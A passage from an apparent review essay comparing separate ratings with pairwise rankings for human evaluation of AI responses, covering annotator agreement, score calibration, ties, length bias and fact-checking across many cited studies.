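These results suggest that two premises of the argument for separate ratings conflict. The difference between two scores is most meaningful when one person gives both within minutes or on the same screen, but that person is then likely to compare the responses. To keep the judgements separate, a developer has to space them out, which adds drift, or use different annotators, which adds a difference in offsets.

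### Evidence that comparisons are less noisy

The strongest evidence for comparison comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who tested ratings against best-worst scaling, a ranking method in which annotators pick only the best and worst of a small set. Crowd workers saw four terms at a time and chose the most positive and the most negative. Those two choices determine the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the middle two unordered. Each term appeared in eight different sets, and ten workers judged each set. A term's score was the percentage of times workers chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative.

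Each method used about 64,000 answers. Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers. The gap was much larger for difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. These phrases probably differ little in how positive they are, so they may be a better guide than the full list to closely matched AI responses.

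However, each best-worst answer involves reading four terms and making two choices. Matching the reliability of ten ratings per term took three best-worst answers per term, so workers read each term an average of 12 times. Single words are quick to read, but reading is much of the work of judging AI responses, so most of the saving from needing fewer answers could disappear. The terms also had no features that could distract workers in the way a response's length or confident tone can.

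Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that the extra information in ratings would settle the choice between ratings and comparisons only if both were equally noisy. This extra information is a common argument for ratings, since two scores can be turned into a comparison but not the reverse. The researchers ran seven tasks on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, each with 100 workers randomly assigned to give numbers or compare pairs. They converted the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error. The figures below come from a revised version of the paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). The last two tasks had no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with each other.

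| Task | Direct comparison | Inferred from numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of circles | 6% wrong | 17% wrong |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% wrong | 17% wrong |
| Distance between cities | 17% wrong | 20% wrong |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% wrong | 29% wrong |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% wrong | 42% wrong |
| Relevance of images to a search | 31% disagreement | 35% disagreement |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% disagreement | 42% disagreement |

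The two columns clearly differ for the circles, though they should be about the same if people compared things by subtracting private scores. If every pair of circles had differed by the same amount, these error rates would mean that the comparison's noise variance was only about 38% of the two rating variances combined. But comparison had a large advantage only for circles and piano notes, which people can compare by looking or listening. In each of the two text tasks, the difference was two points, favouring comparison in one and rating in the other.

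Workers also finished the comparison version faster in all seven tasks. But they gave one answer per pair when comparing and one per item when rating, so the times don't show that a single comparison is faster than a single rating.

Shah and colleagues then worked out how accurately each format can recover the items' true values. With n ratings spread evenly over d items, each item gets n/d ratings, and the expected squared error per item is s² × d/n. With n comparisons, the error is t² × d/n multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on n or d. More judgements therefore reduce the error at the same rate in both formats, and which format is more accurate depends on how noisy each is and how widely the items differ. The bounds on the factor are too loose to give an exact threshold. The model also leaves out offsets, so it makes ratings from different annotators look more accurate than they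 are.

They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. A developer could do this with pairs of responses in which one contains a planted error. A trial is worthwhile because the better format depended on the task in the researchers' own data. When they pooled the answers of five workers, comparisons gave much better estimates of distances, but ratings gave slightly better estimates of the number of spelling mistakes.

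### Making scores more comparable

Developers can try to correct for differences between annotators by, for example, adding the same amount to all of one person's scores or dividing them all by the same positive number. These corrections can't change the preferences inferred from that person's ratings alone, because every winner and tie stays the same. They help when different people rate the two responses, or when a developer combines score gaps from several people.

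Anchored scales, which describe each score and give examples, can also reduce the noise in each rating because annotators don't have to invent their own standards. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a scale for how well a translation preserves meaning. One example of a serious error pairs "James voted for Biden" with "Biden voted for James". Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) averaged 0.55 with this scale, compared with 0.43 for a more general quality scale. The anchors may not explain the whole difference, because the new scale also had a narrower focus and, in this test, four points instead of five.

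Calibration items are responses that every annotator rates and that already have a consensus score. If the consensus average is 3.0 and an annotator's average is 3.2, the developer subtracts 0.2 from all of that annotator's scores. Licht and colleagues used 1,000 such items to compare translation quality across languages, which different people had to judge. The raw average was 4.94 out of 5 for Hindi to English and 4.61 for Portuguese. After calibration, Portuguese was just ahead, at 4.65 to 4.64, which fits Portuguese having more training data. Across all languages, the correlation between the human scores and an automatic measure of translation quality rose from 0.797 to 0.854. There were no true scores to check against, so this is only indirect evidence that calibration helped.

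Standardising needs no extra items. The developer subtracts an annotator's average from each of their scores and divides by the standard deviation of those scores to get a z-score. This removes offset and stretch if all annotators receive equally good batches of responses. Otherwise it also removes real differences in quality. Suppose two annotators have identical standards, but one receives a batch that averages 2.5 and the other a batch that averages 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A response that scores 3 in the weak batch gets a z-score of 0.5, while a better response that scores 4 in the strong batch gets only 0. *ELQA* (2022), which used z-scores for human ratings of answers about English, notes that the calculation also ignores which answers belong to the same question.

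Having one person rate all the responses to a prompt avoids the problem and is often the better choice. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, simulated thousands of possible studies from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. They measured how often a repeat study would rank systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. For English to German, this was about twice as likely when one translator scored every system's version of a document as when translations were assigned to raters at random.

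The researchers also tried giving each translator an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents. This cancels out each translator's general harshness, but it usually worked less well than keeping each document with one translator. Correcting each translator's scores by a single offset is therefore too simple, since people may be stricter about some kinds of text than others. Standardising scores helped most when the researchers had not grouped the translations by document.

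Differences between annotators can be even less regular. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives an example in which one reviewer's 0.2 means the same as another's 0.1, but the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. An offset and stretch estimated from a handful of scores are unlikely to capture that reliably. Wang and Shah quote the chair of a machine learning conference who tried adjusting reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful".

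Wang and Shah nonetheless prove that scores from two such reviewers give some information about which item is better, even when each has rated only one item. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The lenient reviewer's paper always gets the higher score, but the gap is 0.8 if that paper is the better one and only 0.4 if it is the worse one. A rule that picks the paper with the higher score more often when the gap is larger will therefore beat guessing. With one of the formulas they suggest, the rule is right 54% of the time in this example. Rankings contain no information when each person sees only one item, so scores have an advantage here, but it is far too small to rely on for a single pair.

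A fixed budget controls offsets during annotation instead of afterwards. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), people stated how much they would pay for AI responses out of a total that had to cover all the prompts, so nobody could value every response highly. Like standardising, though, this doesn't allow for some people seeing better responses than others, because everyone has the same total.

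Wadhwa and colleagues instead used the reasons that crowd workers wrote for their labels. They gave GPT-4 each label, its explanation and a scoring guide, and asked for a score from 0 to 100. GPT-4 did not see the answer, so it was interpreting a human judgement rather than acting as an LLM judge. Three human experts also scored 145 of the judgements with the same guide. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points, compared with 10.1 for a fixed conversion of the four labels to 0, 30, 70 and 100.

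Most of that improvement came from better spacing between the labels. Simply replacing each label with the average score GPT-4 gave it reduced the error to 8.4. Agreement between workers didn't improve; the rank correlation was 0.33 before rescaling and 0.32 after. The method also left "complete" at 100, so it can't separate the responses crowded at the top. It is most useful for recovering detail from the middle labels, and the developer can change the scoring guide later without collecting new judgements.

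### How many judgements each format needs

Rating n responses takes n judgements, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2.

| Responses to a prompt | Ratings | Every pair | Each response against one reference response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 9 |

Comparing every pair of responses takes fewer judgements than rating each response when there are only two, but more when there are four or more. With ten responses, it takes 45 judgements instead of ten. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (Checco and Demartini, 2016), 600 crowd workers judged ten paintings by comparing every pair, by giving star ratings, and by giving each painting any positive number they liked. The comparisons took longest overall. The workers then saw the three resulting rankings without labels, and 243 preferred the one from their comparisons, against 107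 for the stars and 98 for the free numbers. However, the comparison ranking used more than four times as many judgements as either of the others, and a five-star scale can't rank ten paintings without ties.

Comparing every pair is rarely necessary. Shah and colleagues show that comparing each item with a single reference item is about as accurate for the same total number of comparisons. Comparing each item only with the next one in a chain is much less accurate, because errors build up along the chain. When the budget is fixed, judging more material may also be better than judging the same material twice. In Riley and colleagues' simulations, one rating per translation gave more stable rankings than two ratings for half as many documents.

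An annotator's effort depends on the amount of reading as well as the number of judgements. When an annotator compares every pair among five responses, each response comes up four times, although the annotator may not need to reread it in full. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (2018) describes a compromise in which annotators see five translations of a sentence on one screen and score each one. The annotator's offset cancels whenever a preference is inferred from two of these scores, but the judgements are no longer separate.

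## Experiments that collected both ratings and rankings of overall quality

In two studies, people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses in both formats, rating and ranking. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured how well annotators agreed with each other in each format, while Bansal and colleagues measured how often the two formats produced the same winner. Other researchers have tried both formats on paintings, image captions, translations and messages about vaccines, and several of their studies favour direct comparison.

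### One group of annotators, two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev took 720 pairs of responses from a dataset published by Anthropic, half from its "helpful" portion and half from its "harmless" portion. Their annotators were 33 students on a graduate computer science course, who had an hour of training. The instructions left "quality" undefined so that the students could decide how much helpfulness, harm or invented facts should count.

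Each student judged 40 pairs twice, once by rating each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing A, B or "none". They did the two tasks at different times, with the items in a different order. Two students judged each pair. Since the people and pairs were the same in both formats, any difference in agreement should come from the format or chance.

| | Inferred from ratings | Direct ranking |
|---|---|---|
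| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Same label (strict agreement) | 54% | 59% |
| No conflict (soft agreement) | 86% | 81% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 19% |
| One tie and one winner | 32% | 22% |

The last two rows follow from the two agreement rates. The students contradicted each other more often when they ranked directly, whereas when they rated, one student's scores more often tied while the other's favoured a response. We would expect this if direct ranking pushes people into arbitrary choices, but ratings could also lead to fewer contradictions simply because they produce more ties.

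One way to separate these explanations is to look only at pairs where both students picked a winner. About a fifth of the direct judgements were ties, which implies that the students picked opposite winners in about 28% of the pairs where both picked one. For preferences inferred from ratings, the figure is between 21% and 28% if no more than a third of those preferences were ties. Ratings may therefore have produced slightly fewer contradictions, but ties probably account for much of their lead in soft agreement.

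Dsouza and Kovatchev report no evidence that comparing responses is easier or less ambiguous than scoring them. This is a fair reading of their results and undermines the usual reason for collecting rankings, but the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. With 720 pairs, the five-point gap in strict agreement is close to the largest that chance could plausibly produce.

### Are some pairs ambiguous in both formats?

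Dsouza and Kovatchev also tested whether the same items were ambiguous in both formats. They called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores differed by at least three points. For rankings, they used a five-point score that ran from "A much better" to "B much better". About 10% of items were ambiguous when students rated and 13% when they ranked, but the two sets hardly overlapped. The overlap score was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets and chance would give roughly 0.10 to 0.15.

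They infer that ambiguity depends more on the format than on the responses. The overlap doesn't show this, because with only two annotators, whether a hard pair produces strong disagreement is partly luck. Suppose a third of the pairs are hard, and that in either format the annotators disagree strongly on 30% of the hard pairs and 3% of the easy ones. They would then disagree strongly on 12% of pairs in each format, but on only about 3% in both. The overlap would be about 0.25, even though the same pairs were hard in both formats.

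The same students used both formats, so two students with a lasting difference of opinion about a pair should have disagreed about it in both. The low overlap suggests that many of the large disagreements were one-off mistakes or changes of mind.

### How consistent was each student?

Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each student's rankings with the preferences inferred from the same student's ratings. The labels matched 60% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.50. Between different students using the same format, kappa was about 0.39, so agreement depended more on who judged a pair than on which format they used.

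Dsouza and Kovatchev nonetheless argue that the formats may measure different things, because the same people judging the same responses gave different answers 40% of the time. But their study had no control group that did the same task twice, and people's judgements also change when the format stays the same. In the retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, agreement was only 68%. Although that study used different material, much of the 40% could be ordinary inconsistency.

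Another of their results makes it possible to estimate the effect of the format. They pooled the two students' ratings and rankings, which gave four labels for each pair, and found an alpha of 0.40, the same as for the rankings alone. Pooled alpha is roughly the average agreement across all six ways of matching up four labels:

| Labels matched | Number of matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same student, different formats | 2 | 0.50 |
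| Different students, same format | 2 | 0.38 and 0.40 |
| Different students, different formats | 2 | About 0.31, to bring the average to 0.40 |

By this estimate, changing the format lowers agreement between two people from about 0.39 to 0.31. The format affects the answers, but the two formats seem to measure mostly the same thing.

### How often the formats disagree about the winner

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and rankings disagreed in about 60% of comparisons. Their human data covers 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. Four workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site judged each item in each format, and the researchers combined the judgements of three of them.

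Of the 26 workers, 13 gave ratings and the other 13 gave rankings, so the 60% includes differences between the two groups as well as any effect of the format. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* mistakenly cites the study as evidence that the formats disagree even when the same annotators use both.

The full results show what kind of disagreements these were. Each cell gives a percentage of all pairs.

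| | Ranked equal | Ranked first response higher | Ranked second response higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| Rated first response higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 29.1 |
| Rated second response higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
| Total | 30.9 | 32.0 | 37.1 | 100 |

Ratings and rankings gave the same label to 40.6% of pairs and favoured opposite responses in 14.2%. The other 45% were a tie in one format and a win in the other, so about three-quarters of the disagreements involved a tie.

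The two formats still didn't agree well. Given the totals in the table, unrelated labels would match 33% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.11. Weighted kappa is about 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the students who used both formats in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study. When both formats produced a winner, the winners were opposite in a third of cases, compared with between 17% and 23% for the students.

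The table is also evidence against the premise that equal ratings usually indicate a real tie. The workers who ranked the responses judged them equal in 33% of the pairs with equal ratings, compared with 30% of the pairs with unequal ratings. A tie in one group's ratings therefore barely predicted whether the other group would see a difference. Equal ratings were much more informative in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where the same annotators gave both judgements with both responses in view.

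### Noise within a format

Disagreement between ratings and rankings is informative only if it exceeds the disagreement within each format. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's ranking with the combined ranking of the other three and found 62.7% agreement under their half-point rule for ties. Applying the same rule to the comparison between formats gives 40.6% plus half of 45%, or 63.1%. By this measure, ratings agreed with rankings about as well as one worker's ranking agreed with the combined ranking of three others.

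The two figures are not perfectly comparable. Combining three judgements removes some noise, and the comparison between formats used combined labels for both ratings and rankings, so agreement between formats should have been higher if the format made no difference. But Bansal and colleagues' method of combining judgements may also have added disagreements. They describe rounding the average of three ratings to a whole number, so 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5. When three workers gave three different answers to a ranking question, they picked one at random.

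A third format produced a similar level of disagreement. Annotators saw two responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. Preferences inferred from these ratings disagreed with those inferred from separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see a second response, as Hsee's experiments would lead us to expect. But since the annotators used the same scale both times, noisy labels could also explain the result. Collecting separate ratings twice would have shown which explanation is right.

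Song and colleagues' translation study comes closer to separating the causes, because the same three translators judged each translation in every format. The researchers calculated how often the judgements from two formats put a pair of translations in the same order, counting a tie in both formats as agreement.

| Formats compared | What changed | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
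| Marking errors separately and side by side | Whether translators saw both translations | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| Side by side, marking errors and ranking | The kind of answer | 62.6% | 62.9% |
| Marking errors separately and ranking side by side | Both | 56.8% | 54.0% |

Changing one feature of the task left agreement at about 63%, and changing both lowered it to about 55%. Seeing the translations together and answering with a ranking therefore each seem to have a separate effect. The 63% also reflects ordinary inconsistency, which can't be separated out because nobody repeated the same format. Some mismatches were unavoidable because ranking produced more than twice as many ties as marking errors separately did.

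LLM judges give a different kind of evidence because developers can turn off most of their randomness. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge about 42,000 pairs, and its ratings and rankings disagreed in 58% of them. Kappa, calculated from the totals as before, is only about 0.06. Random variation can't explain much of this disagreement, but the procedure might. The researchers asked the model to compare each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its verdict changed, so many of the "ties" reflected a bias towards one position. GPT-4's ratings and rankings disagreed in 50% of a smaller sample.

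### Did people reward different qualities?

Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their judgements, and the explanations suggest that people looked for different things when rating responses than when ranking them. However, it is unclear which method favours denser responses. In one comparison described in the paper's summary, annotators rated the denser response higher but preferred the more accurate one when they compared the two directly. An example in the main text shows the opposite. The people who ranked the responses liked the dense one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense one down heavily, partly because it seemed not to follow the instructions.

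These individual examples can't establish a general pattern, and the rest of the data doesn't show an obvious one. In the direct rankings, preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and human ratings didn't rise consistently with length. Length is only a rough measure of density, but if one format had strongly favoured dense responses, we might expect some sign of it in these results.

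There is better evidence that the formats disagreed mainly about close pairs. When both formats produced a winner, the gap between the two responses' ratings was larger on average if the winner was the same. The annotators who ranked the pairs also disagreed with each other more often when the formats conflicted. Either a small change in what people notice or random error could reverse a close comparison.

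### Paintings

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* is the most careful study that favours comparison. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works in three categories, with five specialists and 50 works in each. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 on overall quality and on four narrower qualities, such as composition. They then compared 612 pairs in each category on the same qualities and could call a tie.

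The researchers converted each expert's ratings into wins, losses and ties for the same 612 pairs, so both formats had the same three labels.

| | Inferred from ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.306 | 0.373 |
| All five experts agreed | 28.7% | 42.4% |
| At least four experts agreed | 52.7% | 65.6% |

Direct comparison had the higher kappa in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. To make the ratings as good as possible, the researchers showed experts example paintings for each score beforehand and let them look at the examples again at any time. Without the examples, the gap might have been larger.

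The order of the tasks favoured comparison, though, because every expert rated all the paintings first and started the comparisons after a two-day break, when they already knew the paintings. Each painting then appeared in about 24 pairs, so the experts had many chances to settle on an opinion of it. The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, and the ratings took about 7. If the experts had spent some of that extra time rating each painting again, averaging the scores would have reduced the noise in them.

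Differences in how experts used the scale may explain part of the gap. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in only 10% of ratings, while another did so in 81%. Even if the second expert used both scores equally often, they must have given equal scores to about a third of all pairs. Another expert with the same opinions but a more even spread of scores would produce fewer ties, and the difference would count as disagreement in kappa.

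### Vaccine messages

Crowd workers also agreed more often when they compared replies directly in *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*. They judged how well AI-written replies to concerns about vaccines built on an opinion the reader already held, which is a narrower question than overall quality. The researchers randomly assigned workers to rate single replies from 1 to 5 or to compare two replies, with ties allowed. Agreement was 44.2% for ratings and 57.3% for comparisons.

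It is unclear whether the 44.2% refers to the scores themselves or to preferences inferred from them. The text describes it as agreement on the score of a single reply, which has five possible values. But the paper also blames the low figure partly on ties between pairs, which would make sense only for inferred preferences. The answer matters a great deal once we correct for chance:

| Result | Agreement | Expected by chance | Approximate kappa |
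|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 57.3% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Ratings, if the figure is for inferred preferences | 44.2% | 36% | 0.13 |
| Ratings, if the figure is for scores from 1 to 5 | 44.2% | 20% | 0.30 |

These estimates use the paper's tie rates and assume that workers otherwise spread their answers evenly. If the 44.2% refers to inferred preferences, comparison was about twice as reliable as rating. If it refers to raw scores, rating may have been slightly more reliable, though uneven use of the scale would raise chance agreement and reduce the ratings' kappa.

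The choice of annotators mattered at least as much as the format. For a second round of comparisons, the researchers invited back only the best 8% of workers, paid them more, offered bonuses and gave them regular feedback. They did not test ratings with these workers. Agreement on comparisons rose from 57.3% to 73.2%, a bigger increase than the reported gap between formats.

### Small studies of captions and art

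In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people did three tasks. They rated how well ten captions described their images, chose one captioned image from each of ten pairs, and ten times chose between two captions for the same image. The comparisons had no tie option.

| Task | Cohen's kappa between participants | Average gap between items in the original dataset's ratings |
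|---|---|---|
| Ratings converted to preferences | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Comparing captions of different images | 0.85 | 2.57 |
| Comparing captions of the same image | 0.78 | 1.16 |

The tasks used different items, and comparing captions of different images was plainly easier because one caption was usually much better. Comparisons between captions of the same image didn't have this advantage, since those captions were slightly closer in quality than the rated items. Converting the ratings to preferences also favoured the ratings, because Minni and colleagues left out every pair that a participant had scored equally. The published ratings show that this removed 99 of the 360 possible preferences, and between 7 and 24 of each person's 45.

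The main weakness is the small number of judgements. Only four of the 80 choices between captions of the same image went against the majority, so a few different answers would have changed the result noticeably. Comparing captions also saved participants almost no time (about 9.5 seconds per answer instead of 10.2) because they had twice as much to read.

A companion study with a similar design found the opposite. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), seven people rated ten paintings from 1 to 10 for beauty and for how much they liked them, and made ten direct comparisons. The researchers removed two participants who gave constant answers. Averaging the published agreement figures for every pair of remaining participants gives about 72% for converted ratings and 52% for direct comparisons, where choosing at random would give about 50%.

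That result is probably weak evidence about comparison in general, because each figure for direct comparisons rests on only five pairs of paintings and ratings again benefited from dropping ties. Comparisons were much faster this time, taking 10.7 seconds each, against 27.3 for a rating. Still, there is no good reason to cite the caption study as evidence for comparison and ignore the painting study.

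### Rubrics and the influence of length

Comparing responses can help people identify the better one, but for a reason that a developer may not want. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used outputs written to different quality levels, such as "good" and "excellent", so the researchers knew which output was meant to be better. Human annotators either scored outputs with a detailed rubric or said which of two was better. They identified the higher-quality output more often when comparing, and took a median of 1.92 minutes, versus 4.73 with the rubric.

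However, about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of this may not be bias, because an excellent answer may need more words than a good one. But annotators could have achieved much of their accuracy by choosing the longer output, which would mislead them if a model learned to pad its answers. A rubric that awards points for specific content makes it harder for annotators to rely on length, but it also makes the test less informative about simple overall ratings.

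*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), an earlier study of computer-generated gestures for animated characters, found a smaller difference in time. People took 25 seconds per pairwise comparison and 31 seconds with rating scales. The two formats ordered the gestures similarly but not identically, and the paper tentatively recommends pairwise comparison as more reliable.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

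Dsouza and Kovatchev found no clear difference between the two methods, while *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* favours comparison. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how they count ties. If one annotator chooses a tie and another chooses a winner, Dsouza and Kovatchev's weighted kappa counts that as a smaller disagreement than if they had chosen opposite winners. The painting study's Fleiss' kappa counts both equally. We can estimate an unweighted kappa for the students from their strict agreement and tie rates.

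| Study and rule | Inferred from ratings | Direct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Students judging AI responses, weighted | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Students judging AI responses, unweighted | About 0.30 | About 0.36 |
| Experts judging paintings, unweighted | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The estimate for the students' ratings is between 0.28 and 0.31 if 20% to 33% of the inferred preferences were ties. So under the same rule, the gap is almost the same in the two studies. The gap in the painting study might have been smaller with weighted kappa.

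The appropriate rule depends on what the developer does with ties. If a developer collects two judgements per pair and keeps only pairs where both name the same winner, then a pair with one tie and one win is lost but doesn't add a wrong label to the dataset. Judgements that name opposite winners are more worrying, because a developer who had collected only one judgement would have trained on whichever came first. The students produced fewer opposite winners when they rated than when they ranked directly. A developer who trains on ties as a separate label has more reason to prefer strict agreement, which was higher for direct ranking.

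The scale also affects the number of ties. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of responses scored above the midpoint of the seven-point scale, and people gave many of them the top score. This crowding probably helps explain why 41% of pairs had equal ratings. By contrast, the error scores in Song and colleagues' study rarely tied. Neither result shows how a rating scale with well-spread scores would perform.

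Some material is also easier to compare than to score. People can compare two paintings by eye, as they could the circles in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but two long answers are harder to keep in mind. This fits the small differences for chatbot responses and translations, though the vaccine messages would be an exception if their 44.2% refers to inferred preferences.

Vague criteria are a less convincing explanation. In the painting study, comparison helped most with overall quality and artistic conception, which are harder to define than brush technique or colour. The students had no definition of quality, so we might expect comparison to help them even more. But the experts had the same training and scoring guide, so much of their disagreement may have been about where to place a painting on the scale, which comparison can reduce. Two students who disagree about whether a cautious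 answer is better than a helpful one will still disagree when they see both.

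## Judging factual accuracy

Two annotators can disagree about overall quality without either being mistaken, because one may value caution and the other detail. Judgements of accuracy depend less on personal preference. A response that dates Fleming's discovery of penicillin to 1928 is right about the date, whichever other responses the annotator sees. Rating responses separately should therefore work better for accuracy than for overall quality, provided that annotators check the facts.

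### A standard outside the pair

In Hsee's experiments, people needed a second dictionary to judge whether 10,000 entries was a lot. An annotator rating a response's accuracy can check it against an encyclopedia or a source document instead of another response. This outside standard also gives ties a clear meaning, because two answers without errors are equally accurate.

Accuracy ratings also require the annotator to check both answers, whereas a direct ranking can be made after checking only one, or neither if the annotator goes by tone. Suppose each answer in a pair is correct 80% of the time, independently of the other. An annotator who must pick a winner checks only the first answer, chooses it if it is correct and otherwise chooses the second. In the 32% of pairs where exactly one answer is correct, the annotator always picks it. But the annotator also picks a winner in the 64% of pairs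 where both are correct and the 4% where both are wrong. More than two-thirds of the recorded preferences therefore don't reflect a difference in accuracy, and the developer can't tell which ones.

Comparing two answers can also take less fact-checking than rating them. If each answer makes ten claims and they share nine, an annotator who only has to choose the more accurate answer can check just the point where they differ, while an annotator rating them has to check every claim. Errors that both answers share don't affect which is more accurate, but they matter to a developer who wants to know whether either answer is usable.

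However, comparing a response with a second answer can miss errors in details that the second answer omits. If one answer about penicillin adds that Fleming won the Nobel Prize in 1950 (it was 1945), comparing it with an answer that never mentions the prize won't reveal the mistake. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), an LLM judge scores how far a rejected response agrees with the chosen one on the facts. In a second version of the score, the judge also sees the source document, so it can catch errors in details that the chosen response omits.

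People can agree well in either format when the criterion is clear. In *PULSAR* (2026), three experts checked whether two systems' answers to 15 questions contained each of 64 facts from a reference list, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, three people compared pairs of reasoning paths under a detailed protocol. All three agreed on 70 of 100 pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. The tasks differ too much to show which format is better, but both figures are well above the kappas of about 0.4 from Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who had no definition of quality.

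Raters may need more than a reference answer to judge correctness. Six reviewers for *MARO* (2026) rated the correctness of two systems' answers to questions about Korean policy reports, with a reference answer and the relevant passages in view. One system was slightly but significantly more accurate, but the difference was no longer significant after one reviewer re-rated the answers to ten unanswerable questions using clarified instructions. A rating guide therefore has to define a correct response when the sources contain no answer. It also has to specify whether a score reflects the number of errors or the share of claims that are right, since a short answer makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

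### When annotators can't or don't check

An annotator who can't verify a claim gives a weak judgement in any format. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for evaluating long summaries, describes a test in which people had to spot errors that the researchers had planted. Crowd workers were right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time.

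Those figures give a rough idea of the preferences that each group's separate judgements would produce. The table is based on the assumption that annotators label each summary "correct" or "incorrect", make independent mistakes, and are equally good at recognising correct and incorrect ones.

| Annotators | One summary correct: it wins | One summary correct: tie | One summary correct: the other wins | Both correct: tie |
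|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 62% accurate | 38% | 47% | 14% | 53% |
| Freelancers, 90% accurate | 81% | 18% | 1% | 82% |

If the crowd workers judged each response separately, they would miss or reverse most real differences in accuracy, and would still produce an arbitrary winner in nearly half of the pairs where the responses are equally accurate. The choice of annotators matters far more here than any plausible effect of choosing between rating and ranking.

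Expertise doesn't always help, because the evidence may be hard to interpret. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), people judged medical claims separately, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.24 among lay crowd workers and slightly lower among people with biomedical expertise. Letting annotators say that they couldn't verify a claim is a partial remedy, because it keeps unverified claims from getting middling scores that look like judgements. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters research single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and can label them "unsupported" or "disputed" as well as accurate or inaccurate.

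Direct comparison has the same problem. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers planted between one and three errors in one of two long answers. Human annotators called a tie 18% of the time. When they picked a winner, they picked the more accurate answer 77% of the time. Across all pairs, they chose the more accurate answer in about 63% and the less accurate one in 19%.

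People who compare answers may give accuracy little weight unless they know the subject. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) analysed 50 explanations that experts gave for their preferences and 50 from crowd workers. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowd workers 20 times.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) measured how heavily people penalise errors when comparing answers directly. GPT-4 wrote both correct answers and answers with deliberate mistakes to 40 general questions, and annotators chose the better of two answers or called a tie. The paper reports the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives an expected score. The table converts those gaps into the expected score of a correct answer against a flawed one of about the same length, counting a tie as half a win.

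| Errors in the flawed answer | Crowd workers | Expert annotators |
|---|---|---|
| One minor | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor | 58% | 69% |
| Several major | 59% | 83% |

The major errors were obvious. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Yet crowd workers barely preferred the correct answers, and they rated a 100-word answer with several major errors above a correct 50-word one. The experts did better, although they were people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries rather than specialists in the subjects. Their figures are less certain because they judged only 200 pairs.

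Wu and Aji then had annotators compare responses on accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This significantly improved GPT-4's judgements, especially of factual accuracy, but not the crowd workers'. Asking about accuracy separately can't help people who still don't look anything up. Annotators only compared responses and didn't rate each one's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether rating would have led to more checking.

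People asked which answer is better can also have legitimate reasons to prefer the less accurate one. In a small test for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared pairs of answers with the relevant context in view. They rated 39 of the 96 pairs as equally good. In the other 57, their choice matched an LLM judge's correctness scores 41 times. Some of the 16 mismatches may be errors by the people or the judge, but in others people may have chosen the clearer or more complete answer, which the question allowed.

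### Confident tone and missed errors

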